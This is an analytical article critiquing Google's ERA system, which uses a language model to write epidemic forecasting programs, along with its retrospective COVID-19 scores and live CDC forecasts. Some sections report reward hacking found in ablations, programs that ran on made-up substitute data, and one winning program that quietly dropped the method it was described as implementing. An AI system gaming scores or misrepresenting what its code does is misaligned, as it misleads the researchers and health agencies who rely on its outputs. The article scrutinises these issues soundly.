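Eleven of the 28 hybrids, or about 40%, beat both of their parents.

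Eleven of the 28 hybrids beat both parents, which is only slightly more than chance would produce. If combining two models did nothing, the hybrid and its two parents would each have the same chance of scoring best, and about nine hybrids would beat both parents. It is also unclear which versions of the parents the researchers used for the comparison. The chart's caption describes the parents as models "from the CovidHub competition", which could mean the teams' live submissions. If so, a hybrid could beat both parents just by keeping an improvement that ERA made when it replicated one of them.

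The comparison with the ensemble is better evidence for recombination. Ten hybrids beat the ensemble, but only one of the eight replications did, CMU-TimeSeries. Only seven hybrids have CMU-TimeSeries as a parent, so at least three of the ten combined two models whose replications had both lost to the ensemble.

### Ideas from AI research tools

The researchers also took ten ideas from Gemini Deep Research and four from AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses. These were much more ambitious than most submissions to the Hub. One combined a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used to generate images, with an epidemic model to keep its forecasts realistic. Another adjusted the training to distribute errors more fairly.

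Two of the Deep Research ideas beat the ensemble. One, called CounterfactualSimulation, starts with an ordinary median forecast and applies random shocks to it thousands of times. The shocks represent events such as a new variant, and the program calculates the quantiles from the simulated outcomes. If the median is 100 and the program assumes a 5% chance of a variant that raises admissions by half, the 0.99 quantile will be around 150, even if nothing in the recent data suggests a rise.

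The other, RegimeSwitchingDetection, looks for changes in the series' behavior and retrains the model when it finds one. ERA's programs already refit at every forecast date, so the benefit would have to come from how the model uses data from before and after the change.

The winning idea from AI co-scientist, STGNN-AgACI, was a neural network that learns how epidemics in different states affect each other, combined with a method for adjusting the forecast intervals. When the researchers checked the code, they found that ERA had written a much simpler program.

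### How 50 attempts produced 14 winners

| Source of the idea | Models tried | Beat the ensemble | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication of a Hub model | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Recombination of two Hub models | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| AI co-scientist | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| **Total** | **50** | **14** | **28%** |

The abstract reports that 14 ERA models beat the ensemble but doesn't mention that there were 50 in total. According to Brenner's reply in the *Peer Review File*, nine of the other 36 did worse than the Hub baseline, as did three of the teams' submissions. The remaining 27 ERA models finished between the baseline and the ensemble. Each search produced 2,000 programs, so the 50 models were selected from 100,000.

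The table seems to favor recombination, but the numbers are so small that the replications' poor record could easily be chance. Of the 36 replications and hybrids, 11 beat the ensemble. Eight picked at random from the 36 would include at most one of those 11 about 21% of the time.

Google Retrospective's loss is similarly hard to interpret. It is weak evidence that method descriptions help ERA write better models, because Google Retrospective is only one model without a description, and 36 of the 50 searches with descriptions also failed to beat the ensemble. Brenner told Referee 7 that the researchers had chosen the three dates "blindly," which would rule out picking them to flatter ERA, and that the dates happened to fall in a poor stretch for Google Retrospective.

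### Inside the best model

The model that scored 11.63 combines CEPH-Rtrend_covid, which models how infection spreads, with CMU-climate_baseline, which predicts from past years.

CEPH-Rtrend_covid responds to what is happening now, but an error in its reproduction number compounds from week to week. If a state has 100 admissions and the number falls by 10% a week, it will have 66 after four weeks. A forecast of a 20% weekly fall would be 10 admissions too low in the first week and 25 too low in the fourth.

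For each target week, CMU-climate_baseline takes admissions from the seven weeks around the same date in earlier years, starting in 2022. For a week in mid-April 2025, that gives 21 values per state, which is too few to estimate a 1% or 99% quantile reliably. The model therefore computes a second set of quantiles from the pooled admission rates of all the states, and averages the two sets. Its error doesn't accumulate over the four horizons, because it doesn't base each week's forecast on the previous week's forecast.

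If the climatology model predicted 100 admissions for that fourth week, it would be 34 too high. A simple average of the two forecasts would be about 70, or 4 or 5 too high. This is an illustration, because the researchers confirm in their notes that the winning program followed both methods but don't explain how it combined them.

The two models tended to err in opposite directions during the live season. NFIDD scored the teams' submissions from November 2024 to July 2025 and split each average WIS into penalties for predicting too high, predicting too low, and interval width.

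| Live model | WIS | Too high | Too low | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 41.2 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 20.2 |
| UMass-ar6_pooled | 47.1 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| UMass-gbqr | 51.0 | 6.2 | 30.4 | 14.4 |
| CEPH-Rtrend_covid | 52.6 | 7.5 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Hub baseline | 59.7 | 11.8 | 27.0 | 20.8 |
| CMU-climate_baseline | 130.4 | 61.8 | 3.1 | 65.5 |

These scores are higher than those in the ERA paper because they include national forecasts. NFIDD warns that missing submissions make its full ranking unreliable, but every model shown here submitted forecasts in at least 32 weeks.

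CEPH-Rtrend_covid lost about three times as many points for forecasts that were too low as for ones that were too high. The climatology model had the opposite imbalance, losing about twenty times as many points for forecasts that were too high. Combining the two models could cancel some of both errors, provided the program didn't give climatology too much weight.

### Why the simple models keep coming back

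Climatology and the six-week autoregression, UMass-ar6_pooled, are the most common parents among the ten winning hybrids. Aygün and colleagues conclude that the most effective strategies start from historical averages and recent trends, then add something more complex. They don't state how often each parent appears. Ten hybrids have 20 parents drawn from eight models, so each model would appear 2.5 times on average, and a modest lead over that could be chance.

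The autoregression's good performance is unsurprising, since it had the best live score of the eight models and data from the last few weeks improves nearly any forecast for next week.

Climatology alone had more than twice the baseline's error, but the researchers' notes on the code suggest one reason it could still be useful in hybrids. In the hybrid with UMass-gbqr, statistics from past seasons are inputs to the machine-learning model, which can learn when to ignore them. When ERA combined climatology with the neural network UM-DeepOutbreak, the program used boosted trees to predict the central trend and past seasons to set the spread. In the hybrid with UMass-ar6_pooled, the time of year helps determine how uncertain the autoregressive forecast should be. None of these programs has to rely on climatology for the level of admissions, and predicting that level was climatology's main weakness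 in a winter with an unusually small wave.

The time of year may also have helped. By April the winter wave is normally over, so forecasts that stay close to the seasonal norm or continue a gentle trend are less likely to go badly wrong. The same analysis for December might produce a different list of top parents.

### Narrow intervals in a quiet month

In the second round of review, Referee 7 described the best model's forecasts as "apparently linear" but very effective. The researchers agreed with the referee in a figure caption that ERA's narrower intervals were an advantage, based on plots for California, Washington DC, Florida and New York.

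Narrower intervals could explain the best ERA model's entire 1.22-point lead. In NFIDD's scores, the width of the ensemble's intervals made up about half of its WIS. If the same was true in April, width contributed about 6.3 of the ensemble's 12.85 points. Making every interval a fifth narrower would then have lowered its score by nearly 1.3 points, as long as no more outcomes fell outside the intervals.

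That improvement would be hard to repeat all year. Over the live season, the ensemble's 90% intervals contained 91% of outcomes, so their width was about right. Forecasts that narrowed them by a fifth every week would have scored worse when admissions changed direction.

This is close to Referee 7's original worry about low, narrow forecasts. But the Hub baseline, whose median is a flat line, did worse than both the ensemble and Google Retrospective, so the best model also had to get the direction roughly right. A breakdown of its April score like NFIDD's would show how much of its lead came from better medians and how much from narrower intervals.

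### Picking the best of 50

Someone who tries many models on a short test will usually find one that looks better than it is. Suppose all 50 ERA models were exactly as good as the ensemble, but luck over the three dates moved each model's score up or down by a standard deviation of 0.54 points. That is about 4% of the ensemble's score. On average, the best of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is 2.25 standard deviations better than the mean. The expected lead of the luckiest model is then

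2.25 × 0.54 ≈ 1.2 points

which is the lead that the best hybrid actually had.

The 50 models weren't independent, because hybrids share parents and the same language model wrote all the programs. If they were equivalent to ten independent models, the multiplier would be 1.54 instead of 2.25, and the standard deviation from luck would have to be 0.79 points, or 6%. Either amount of luck is plausible in a test that covers six weeks of admissions. For example, Google Retrospective beat the ensemble by about 10% over the season but lost to it by 12% in this test.

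The researchers counted every model that beat the ensemble, so they didn't inflate the count of 14 by picking the best. But all 14 wins are against the same ensemble forecasts for the same weeks. If the ensemble's intervals were too wide that month, every model with narrower ones would tend to beat it, and 14 wins would be little more evidence than one or two. Fourteen is also fewer than the 25 or so wins expected from 50 models exactly as good as the ensemble, so the typical ERA model was probably worse than the ensemble on these dates.

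Referee 7 asked whether the validation scores had indicated which models would win. Brenner replied that the best model on the test dates had ranked second on the validation dates, and that the two rankings were broadly similar but not identical. This is evidence against pure luck, because if the validation ranking had been meaningless, the winner would have had only a 2 in 50 chance of being in its top two.

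The agreement is still weaker than it looks, because for half the combinations of test date and horizon, the outcomes also counted toward the validation scores. The two periods are also adjacent, so a model that suited a quiet spring would do well in both.

A simpler problem is that 11.63, the score the researchers highlight, belongs to the model that ranked second in validation. ERA's own rule is to choose the model with the best validation score, so a forecaster who followed it in April would have submitted the first-ranked model. That model's test score is therefore the fairest estimate of what the exercise could have achieved.

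The researchers list no other test dates for the 50 models, so there is no published score for the best hybrid in winter. Running the 14 winning programs on the rest of the season would take a few hours of processor time and would resolve much of the uncertainty about their performance.

### Reading the code

Experts also read the programs to check whether each one followed its description. ERA selects programs only by score, so a program can depart from its instructions if doing so improves its score. The researchers judged that 45 of the 50 programs followed their instructions, four followed them partially and one did not.

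The standard was fairly generous, as these entries from the supplement to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* illustrate.

| Idea | What ERA's program did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Combine genomic and wastewater data | Used mock calls to outside data services | Follows |
| Use signals of people's behavior | Simulated the outside data | Follows |
| Include policy changes and links between states (CSTGT) | Invented a policy variable and used a simplified, fixed network | Follows |
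| Merge climatology with the neural network OHT_JHU-nbxd | Fed seasonal quantiles into boosted decision trees | Follows |
| STGNN-AgACI | Used autoregression with boosted decision trees | Does not follow |

Three of the ten Deep Research programs ran on made-up data. ERA had only admissions and population figures, so a program that needed wastewater measurements could run only if the language model wrote a substitute for them. The program's structure might match the description, but the test doesn't show whether wastewater data would improve the forecasts. None of the three is among the 14 winners. A program with made-up inputs could still get a respectable score, since a model can learn to ignore a useless input, and someone who later installed it might assume it was using real measurements.

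According to the notes, ERA also often replaced complicated methods with gradient boosting. All four AI co-scientist programs used LightGBM, a standard software library for it, and the researchers judged that none of the four fully followed its instructions. At least seven of the 28 hybrids used it too, including some whose parents were a neural network and a model without any boosting. This was probably sensible, because boosted trees train quickly and can work with a few thousand examples, while large neural networks usually need more. But it means the 50 strategies are less varied than their names suggest.

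Referee 5 raised the risk that a program might score well by exploiting a flaw in the test. Brenner answered that people have to read the code to prevent this, that the researchers had done so, and that they had kept test scores out of the search. Brenner added that reading the programs takes far less time than inventing such methods would have.

Their reading did reveal an important mismatch between one winning program and its description. The September 2025 preprint describes STGNN-AgACI as one of several "significant conceptual leaps beyond the existing Hub models", with a neural network that models how states influence each other. The program that beat the ensemble had no such network and left out the planned method for adjusting the intervals. It was an autoregressive model with boosted trees, built from the same techniques as UMass-ar6_pooled and UMass-gbqr, which were already in the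 Hub.

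## Live forecasts since the study

In November 2025 Google began submitting weekly influenza forecasts to CDC, and it soon added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another cause of winter hospital admissions. These forecasts test ERA's models on outcomes that were not yet known when the forecasts were made. According to Google, its influenza model ranked first in CDC's evaluation of the 2025-26 season. The COVID-19 results are more relevant to the original study, but Google has described them less precisely.

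### What a live test settles

A live test removes the four advantages that ERA may have had in the retrospective comparisons. For the reference date of 10 January 2026, for example, the regular deadline was Wednesday 7 January. The newest admissions figure was that day's preliminary count for the week ending 3 January, and the last week to forecast ended on 31 January. A team couldn't have picked a program because it did well in the forecast weeks, its language model couldn't have read about them, its researchers didn't know how they would turn out, and hospitals hadn't yet corrected the latest counts.

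Teams submit their forecasts through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Software checks each file's format and adds it to the Hub's repository. The repository keeps a dated history of changes, so anyone can later look up what a team predicted and when.

Live forecasters also have to work with an incomplete latest count, which ERA's programs didn't have to do in the study. They may first have to estimate the final count, which epidemiologists call nowcasting. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a live system that included a nowcasting step before every forecast. The nowcasts were mostly good, but the Christmas break made some models' estimates too high in early January.

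CDC also extended two COVID-19 forecast deadlines over the holidays. Forecasts for the reference date of 27 December 2025 were due on Monday 29 December, and those for 3 January were due on Sunday 4 January. By each deadline, the week covered by the horizon 0 forecast had already ended, although its admissions count wasn't out yet. Every team had the same extensions, so they shouldn't have favored Google.

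A live test can't rule out luck. It also scores a team rather than a fixed program, since people can change the model during the season, as Carnegie Mellon's forecasters did in January 2025. And it doesn't directly check the retrospective scores of 26 and 29, which came from other models in another season.

### Google's COVID-19 entry

Google's team forecasts hospital admissions for individual states in the Forecast Hub, under the model name Google_SAI-Ensemble. *Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* (Google Research, 2026) dates the team's first COVID-19 submissions to late 2025 and presents the live forecasts as a continuation of the ERA study.

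Google has made three claims of varying strength about the results. In April 2026, Google Research reported that the company was "at or near the top" of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19 for the period in which it had submitted forecasts. In mid-May, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues reported in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) that their ensemble of machine-written models "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC ensembles. Four days later, Dorfman and Brenner published a chart in which Google had the best season-averaged accuracy for all three viruses.

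Neither the text of the two blog posts nor the abstract of the paper by Martinson and colleagues gives a COVID-19 score. "Matched or outperformed" could describe a lead of 1% or one of 10%, which was ERA's lead in the season-long retrospective comparison. The live results are therefore an encouraging sign that ERA's forecasts are better than the ensemble's, but they don't show by how much.

The leaderboards behind the April claim are not fully independent of Google. Nicholas Reich, the UMass Amherst professor who runs them, is a consultant on the forecasting project and a co-author of the paper on the live season. This conflict of interest matters less than it otherwise would because the forecasts and the admissions data are public, so anyone can recalculate the scores. RSV had no public leaderboard in April, so Google relied on its own analysis. But in May, Dorfman and Brenner wrote that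 ERA ranked at or near the top of public CDC leaderboards for all three viruses.

Delphi, which has its own model in the competition, runs a separate scoring page. By February 2026 its COVID-19 charts included Google_SAI-Ensemble and 19 other entries, among them the Hub ensemble and the Hub baseline. The charts plot an eight-week moving average of the WIS, the WIS per person, and the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals. Readers can average each team's scores over all its forecasts or over a set common to the teams. The common set is fairer to a team that joined late, as Google did. The charts don't give a score for the whole season, and Delphi doesn't present the results in a table.

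#### Two scales that are easy to confuse

Google Research's April ranking uses the WIS on log-transformed values, while the retrospective scores of 26 and 29 use untransformed values. The two scales can rank models differently, so even an exact score from that ranking wouldn't show whether the live lead was as large as the retrospective one.

The May chart needs a different adjustment because Dorfman and Brenner give the CDC ensemble a relative WIS of 1, whereas CDC gives that value to the baseline. If the ensemble scored 0.60 against the baseline and Google scored 0.57, Google's bar on the May chart would be at 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. The same forecasts would be 43% better than the baseline and 5% better than the ensemble, so a reader who confused the two scales would badly misjudge Google's lead.

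### How the live system differs from the one in the study

Google Retrospective used one program at a time. The live entry combines several, which can reduce error even if no single program improves. If $k$ programs have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

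With ten programs, the typical error falls by about 26% if the correlation is 0.5, but by less than 5% if it is 0.9.

The benefit depends on how different the programs are. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that models in the human-made hubs often use the same methods and data even when they look different, and so tend to make similar errors. This problem could be worse for programs that all come from one system. Martinson and colleagues describe their models as methodologically diverse, but the earlier ERA programs were less varied than their names suggested.

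The newer system partly remedies that with an automated judge, which checks during the search whether programs' structure follows the scientific theory they are supposed to implement. In the three-date comparison, people checked this only after the search was over. A judge inside the search could reject a program that departs from its description before ERA rewrote it hundreds of times to improve it.

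Martinson and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure its effect. They found that optimizing a log-scale error prevents reward hacking, which means raising the score without getting better at the real task. This implies that reward hacking occurred in searches that optimized some other score. ERA's searches in the original study minimized the ordinary WIS, so the finding gives some support to Referee 7's worry about low, narrow forecasts. But the ablations used past seasons, so hindsight could affect them as it could the original tests.

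The paper's title calls the system autonomous, which describes how it writes and tests programs but not how much people did during the season. Someone had to choose the score and how to combine the programs, and might also have dropped a program that gave strange results. Google Research credits five people, including Reich, with leading the forecasting work. A live result is therefore evidence of what this team can do with ERA, and a health department running the same software without them might not do as well.

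### Competing with an ensemble that includes Google

Google's live forecasts became part of the CDC ensembles that Google was trying to beat. This didn't happen in the retrospective comparisons, because Google wasn't a Hub team in 2024-25.

The effect is small when there are many teams. Suppose 11 models predict these median admissions for a state:

84, 90, 95, 101, 104, **108**, 112, 115, 121, 130, 150

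The ensemble uses the median, 108. If Google submits 98, there are 12 values and the median is 106, halfway between 104 and 108. The median would also be 106 if Google submitted 60. Adding one team can move the median only part of the way to a neighboring value, however extreme that team's forecast is.

If Google's forecasts are better than most, including them in the ensemble will usually improve it slightly and shrink Google's lead over it. This makes the live comparison slightly less favorable to Google than the retrospective one. For influenza the difference is probably negligible, because about 30 models contributed forecasts for a typical state. It could be substantial for RSV, because CDC shows an RSV ensemble whenever at least two models are available, and with only two, each would have half the weight.

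Every team's file is public, so a researcher can remove this effect by recalculating the median without Google for each place, horizon and quantile. Comparing the recalculated median with the official forecast would also show how much Google's participation improved the official forecast, which may matter more to CDC than whether Google beat it.

CDC warns in its *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* that individual models can outperform an ensemble, especially one with few members. Matching the RSV ensemble is therefore a weaker achievement than matching the influenza ensemble. Martinson and colleagues emphasize that the system coped with a "cold start" for RSV, when there is little past data to learn from.

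### First place in influenza

The influenza season has the best official documentation. On 30 September 2026, CDC published its evaluation of the 2025-26 season of FluSight, its influenza forecasting challenge. The evaluation covers forecasts of weekly hospital admissions from 22 November 2025 to 20 May 2026 for the 50 states, Washington DC and the whole country. Thirty-four teams contributed 53 models, 39 of which met the conditions for ranking, including submitting at least 75% of the forecasts.

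The FluSight ensemble came 7th of the 39. It was also one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

*Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced Google's first place the same day. The top-ranked model is almost certainly Google_SAI-FluEns, the only Google entry among the contributors in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026). Delphi tracks a second Google model, Google_SAI-FluBoostQR, whose name suggests boosted trees and quantile regression. Google Research attributes the company's influenza forecasts to ERA, as do Dorfman and Brenner.

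A rank doesn't show the margin. First place would mean very little in practice if the top models had relative WIS values of 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60, while a lead of 0.50 over 0.60 would be remarkable. Six models, including Google's winner, finished ahead of the ensemble. At most one of the other five could have been Google's second model, so it was possible to beat the ensemble that season without ERA.

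Unlike most of its rivals, Google's model, Google_SAI-FluEns, appears in CDC's end-of-season charts for the states but not for the country as a whole. A model can leave out one of 52 places and still be eligible, but the omission can affect the ranking. If CDC pooled state and national forecasts, the ensemble's rank could depend heavily on its national performance, while Google's depended only on the states. Scoring both on the states alone would give a more direct comparison.

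#### The weeks when forecasts failed

Influenza admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked in the week ending 27 December, at more than 40,000 nationally. CDC classed the season as moderate. Both the 50% and 95% intervals of the ensemble's national forecasts missed the increase in late December and the decline in mid-January.

CDC found that forecasts in general were less accurate when influenza trends were changing rapidly. The German teams had similar trouble in 2024-25, when many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe respiratory infections treated in hospital, some models predicted a downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February.

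Google's overall rank doesn't show whether its model did better in these weeks. The model might have anticipated the December rise, or it might have missed the rise like the others and gained its lead from slightly narrower intervals during the long decline from February to May. The difference matters to hospitals, which need the warning in December. One could find out by comparing Google's model with the ensemble on forecasts filed in the two or three weeks before each change of direction, and by checking how often outcomes fell inside the model's 95% intervals.

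### What carries over to COVID-19

CDC designed the two challenges to be similar. In both, teams submit quantile forecasts of weekly admissions reported through the same national system, with the same horizons, file format and Wednesday deadline. A system built for one challenge can be entered in the other with few changes, and several teams enter both.

Google won the influenza ranking without access to later corrections, even though corrected data had helped Delphi's influenza model far more than its COVID-19 model the season before. This helps to answer one doubt about the original study, because it shows that models written by ERA can do well without corrected data. It doesn't show how much corrected data helped Google Retrospective.

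Forecasting skill carries over less reliably from influenza to COVID-19. Influenza in the US usually has one main wave each winter, and a model can learn much from the timing and shape of earlier waves. COVID-19 has a shorter history and, as 2024-25 showed, a less dependable winter wave. A model that relies on seasonal patterns could therefore forecast influenza well and COVID-19 badly.

The live COVID-19 forecasts are still better evidence on COVID-19 than the official influenza ranking. Someone could use their public record to answer the question that the season-long retrospective comparison left unresolved, by scoring Google_SAI-Ensemble, the Hub ensemble and the Hub baseline on the same states, weeks and horizons. Using the ordinary WIS would allow a rough comparison with ERA's earlier 10% lead.

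### How much one season can show

A model's rank can change a great deal from one year to the next. InfluPaint, a FluSight model from the University of North Carolina, uses a diffusion model to fill in the rest of an influenza season, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) gives its live results for two seasons:

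| Season | Average WIS | Rank by average WIS | Relative WIS | Rank by relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 | 61.9 | 24th of 27 | 1.10 | 20th of 27 |
| 2024-25 | 97.9 | 1st of 36 | 0.71 | 11th of 36 |

WIS rises with admissions, so InfluPaint's higher average WIS in the second season doesn't mean that the model got worse. Its developers had improved the training data and the algorithm between the two seasons, so its rise in rank was probably due at least partly to better forecasts.

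Rankings in the second season also depended on the measure, with InfluPaint first by one and 11th by the other. Missing forecasts are a likely reason for the difference, since a model needed to submit only 70% of the weekly forecasts to qualify. CDC used relative WIS as its main measure for 2025-26, so missing forecasts could distort Google's first place less than they could InfluPaint's.

The ensemble's record is steadier. It was "one of the most robust forecasts" of the 2023-24 season, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. Hines and colleagues reviewed ten years of FluSight and found that performance varied by season and no type of model was consistently the best, but the ensemble ranked among the top performers. Schienle reports that in Germany the ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models. A 7th place out of 39 is consistent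 with this record.

Google's influenza model finished first, but if the 12 models that beat the baseline everywhere had been equally good, each would have had about a 1 in 12 chance of doing so. Its first place is therefore strong evidence that it belongs in the leading group, and much weaker evidence that it is the best model in that group. The season also had only one national wave, so the models were tested on a single rise and fall.

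Results for several viruses are more informative than a single ranking. If Google had the same 1 in 12 chance for COVID-19, and the two results were independent, luck alone would put it first in both once in 144 seasons. The true chance is higher because both sets of forecasts come from the same winter and reporting system. Google's chart showing it ahead for all three viruses also appeared on 19 May, a day before the last influenza forecasts were due. A second season of live forecasts would be a better test, especially if Google named in advance the model it wanted judged.

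## What automated model-writing changes in epidemic forecasting

A tool like ERA can be useful to a health agency even if its models only match the Hub ensemble. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* estimates that ERA cuts the time to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. How much this helps depends on whether past data can show which program is better.

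### Rebuilding, refitting and adding models

Forecast hubs depend on volunteers, and they lose a good model when its team stops submitting. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that LNQ-ens1 beat all the other models of weekly COVID-19 cases on most measures, but its team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. According to its public description, LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, using weights the team chose by hand each week.

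ERA could write a replacement from that description, as it did for eight Hub models, but the replacement might be less accurate. Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether LNQ-ens1 did well because of one of its components, its data or the hand-chosen weights. To help find out, ERA could write versions with and without each part for researchers to score on the same weeks.

The tool could also save work when a hub adds a forecasting target. In June 2025 the Forecast Hub began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, according to CDC. An ERA user could change the outcome data, rerun the search and have a first model within days, if the new series included enough past data.

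The benefit of refitting through the season is less certain. Lopez and colleagues found that models' skill differed between growth, peak, decline and the quiet periods between waves, which is a reason to let the method change. But if an agency replaces its program every two weeks, a sudden jump in the forecast could come from the new code instead of the epidemic. Running the old program alongside the new one for a few weeks would show which caused the jump.

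ERA could also supply extra members for an ensemble. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra members improve accuracy, using a year of European hub forecasts of cases and deaths in five countries. It compared ensembles built from every combination of models with enough shared forecasts against the median of all the models. Most of the improvement came from going from two models to four. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) similarly found in US data that an ensemble needs more than three models to be reliably accurate, and that each further model adds less.

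The US Hub already has far more than four models, so it would gain little just from adding more. A smaller country could gain more. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes a government ensemble that averaged 3.03 models. The first Omicron wave was the only time all four of its teams contributed, and it was also when the ensemble performed worst, so its record doesn't show whether a fourth model helped.

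### Where a forecast score gives no guidance

Early in a new epidemic, ERA has no data to score programs on. The validation scores for Google Retrospective used six forecast dates and four horizons, which requires nine weeks of admissions, plus earlier weeks for the programs to learn from. If admissions double every week, they grow about 500-fold in nine weeks.

Researchers can use real or simulated data from other outbreaks in place of past data on the current disease. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026) trained models on older respiratory diseases and simulated outbreaks, without any COVID-19 data, and tested them on US COVID-19 cases from June 2020 to December 2022. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* compares the current outbreak with a library of simulated ones. On US COVID-19 data, the method's prediction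 intervals contained about the expected share of outcomes, although those at 80% and above contained slightly too few.

ERA could search for the program that best forecasts a library of simulated epidemics. That program's accuracy on the real disease would depend on how well the simulator's designers had guessed the way the disease spreads.

Policy questions are harder, because more data can't show what would have happened under a different policy. In *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, nine teams projected hospitalizations and deaths under six scenarios, which combined different vaccine recommendations with different levels of immune escape (a new variant's ability to evade existing immunity). A policymaker wants to know the difference between two scenarios, such as how many hospitalizations a broader recommendation would prevent. At most one of the six could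 happen, so nobody can observe that difference and check the projected one against it.

Two programs with the same WIS can give very different estimates of a policy's effect. For example, one might include a variable for vaccination, while the other only extends the recent trend in admissions. The second would show no benefit from a vaccine campaign, however well it forecasts.

A good forecast also doesn't show why an epidemic is growing. Changes in behavior, vaccination and immunity can all affect transmission, and CDC's *Rt*, a chapter of the agency's modeling handbook, warns that an estimate of the trend can't separate their effects without further data.

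Aygün and colleagues distinguish predictive models from "genuine scientific discovery", which requires reasoning about theories, causal mechanisms and mathematical frameworks. They also say their underlying system goes well beyond prediction, toward discovery. For COVID-19, however, the search optimized only forecast accuracy, so a program's accurate forecasts are weak evidence for any theory of transmission it contains.

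They also warn that ERA lowers the expertise needed to run advanced models in sensitive fields. A health department could end up relying on a program that nobody on its staff understands. Three of ERA's programs in the April comparison ran on made-up outside data, and someone had to read the code to notice.

### What happens when many teams use the same tool

Becker and colleagues also tested whether including only the better models improves an ensemble. At each forecast date they took the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. These ensembles scored about the same as the ensemble of all models, though for deaths they were more often worse than better. Some small ensembles beat the full one, but it was unclear how to identify them in advance. The researchers recommend collecting about four to six models and taking the plain median.

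This result casts some doubt on ERA's method of choosing its winning program by recent scores. The comparison isn't exact, because selection is more useful when there are poor models to remove. ERA starts with thousands of programs, many of them bad, while the European pool contained no clearly poor models. But Becker and colleagues suspect that recent performance doesn't reliably predict performance over the next few weeks, and that would still affect ERA's final choice among its good programs. Submitting the median of the top five programs' forecasts might be safer than submitting the winner's.

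Ensembles don't always beat their best members. The German ensemble that Schienle describes did not consistently beat its members in 2024-25, unlike ensembles in earlier related projects. But *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) had already found that ensembles of forecasts from 13 teams did well without clearly dominating. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) put the US ensemble's lead over the best single model during the pandemic at only 1%.

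The ensemble is still the safer choice, but its small lead could easily disappear if many teams adopted the same model-writing tool and their models became more alike.

Suppose 12 teams have equally accurate models, the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, and the ensemble averages their forecasts. Some teams then switch to a shared tool that writes models whose typical error is 10% lower but whose errors are more correlated with one another. The table shows the ensemble's typical error, where 1 is the typical error of one original model.

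| Teams using the tool | Correlation of 0.7 among their models | Correlation of 0.9 among their models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| All 12 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

If six teams switch and the correlation is 0.9, each has a better model than before, but the ensemble is slightly worse. If all 12 switch, the ensemble's error rises by 17%. No team would see the problem in its own scores, which would all have improved. Taking a median, as the Hub does, wouldn't remove these shared errors.

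The damage might be smaller, because human teams already use similar data and methods. Becker and colleagues also found no clear link between an ensemble's diversity and its performance, whether they sorted models by type or measured how far apart the models' forecasts were. And teams could give the tool different instructions, so that one gets a transmission model and another a seasonal one.

However, the European pool included no near-identical models, so the study can't rule out harm from them. ERA could realistically produce near-identical programs, since it often replaced more complicated methods with boosted trees. The concern seems justified if half the teams in a hub use one tool, and fairly minor if only one or two do.

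CDC has every team's forecasts, so it could monitor how closely their errors agree without restricting anyone. If teams declared which tools they had used, CDC could combine near-identical models into one ensemble member before taking the median.

### Failures when cases rise

In the 9.7 million case forecasts that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The intervals therefore missed more than ten times as often as intended. Models generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling.

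The ensemble also failed. In November 2020, its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories even one week ahead. CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, case counts in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

Hospital admissions are probably easier to forecast than cases. Reported cases are one of the first signs of a wave, so models of deaths and hospitalizations can use them as an early signal. Lopez and colleagues suggest this is one reason US death forecasts and French hospitalization forecasts did better. In the mild 2024-25 season, the Hub ensemble's intervals for admissions were about the right width.

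Still, admissions forecasts have had similar trouble. In September 2021 the older US hub dropped hospitalization forecasts more than 14 days ahead from its main ensemble because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2022–23 the influenza ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. While admissions were rising and peaking that winter, only one model kept its coverage above 80%, LUCompUncertLab-humanjudgment, whose name indicates that it relied on people's judgment. One model in one winter is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to replace every human forecaster with a program.

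Automated search could make this weakness worse, because validating on quiet weeks favors narrow intervals just before a wave begins. ERA's COVID-19 programs also had no early signal such as case counts or emergency department visits.

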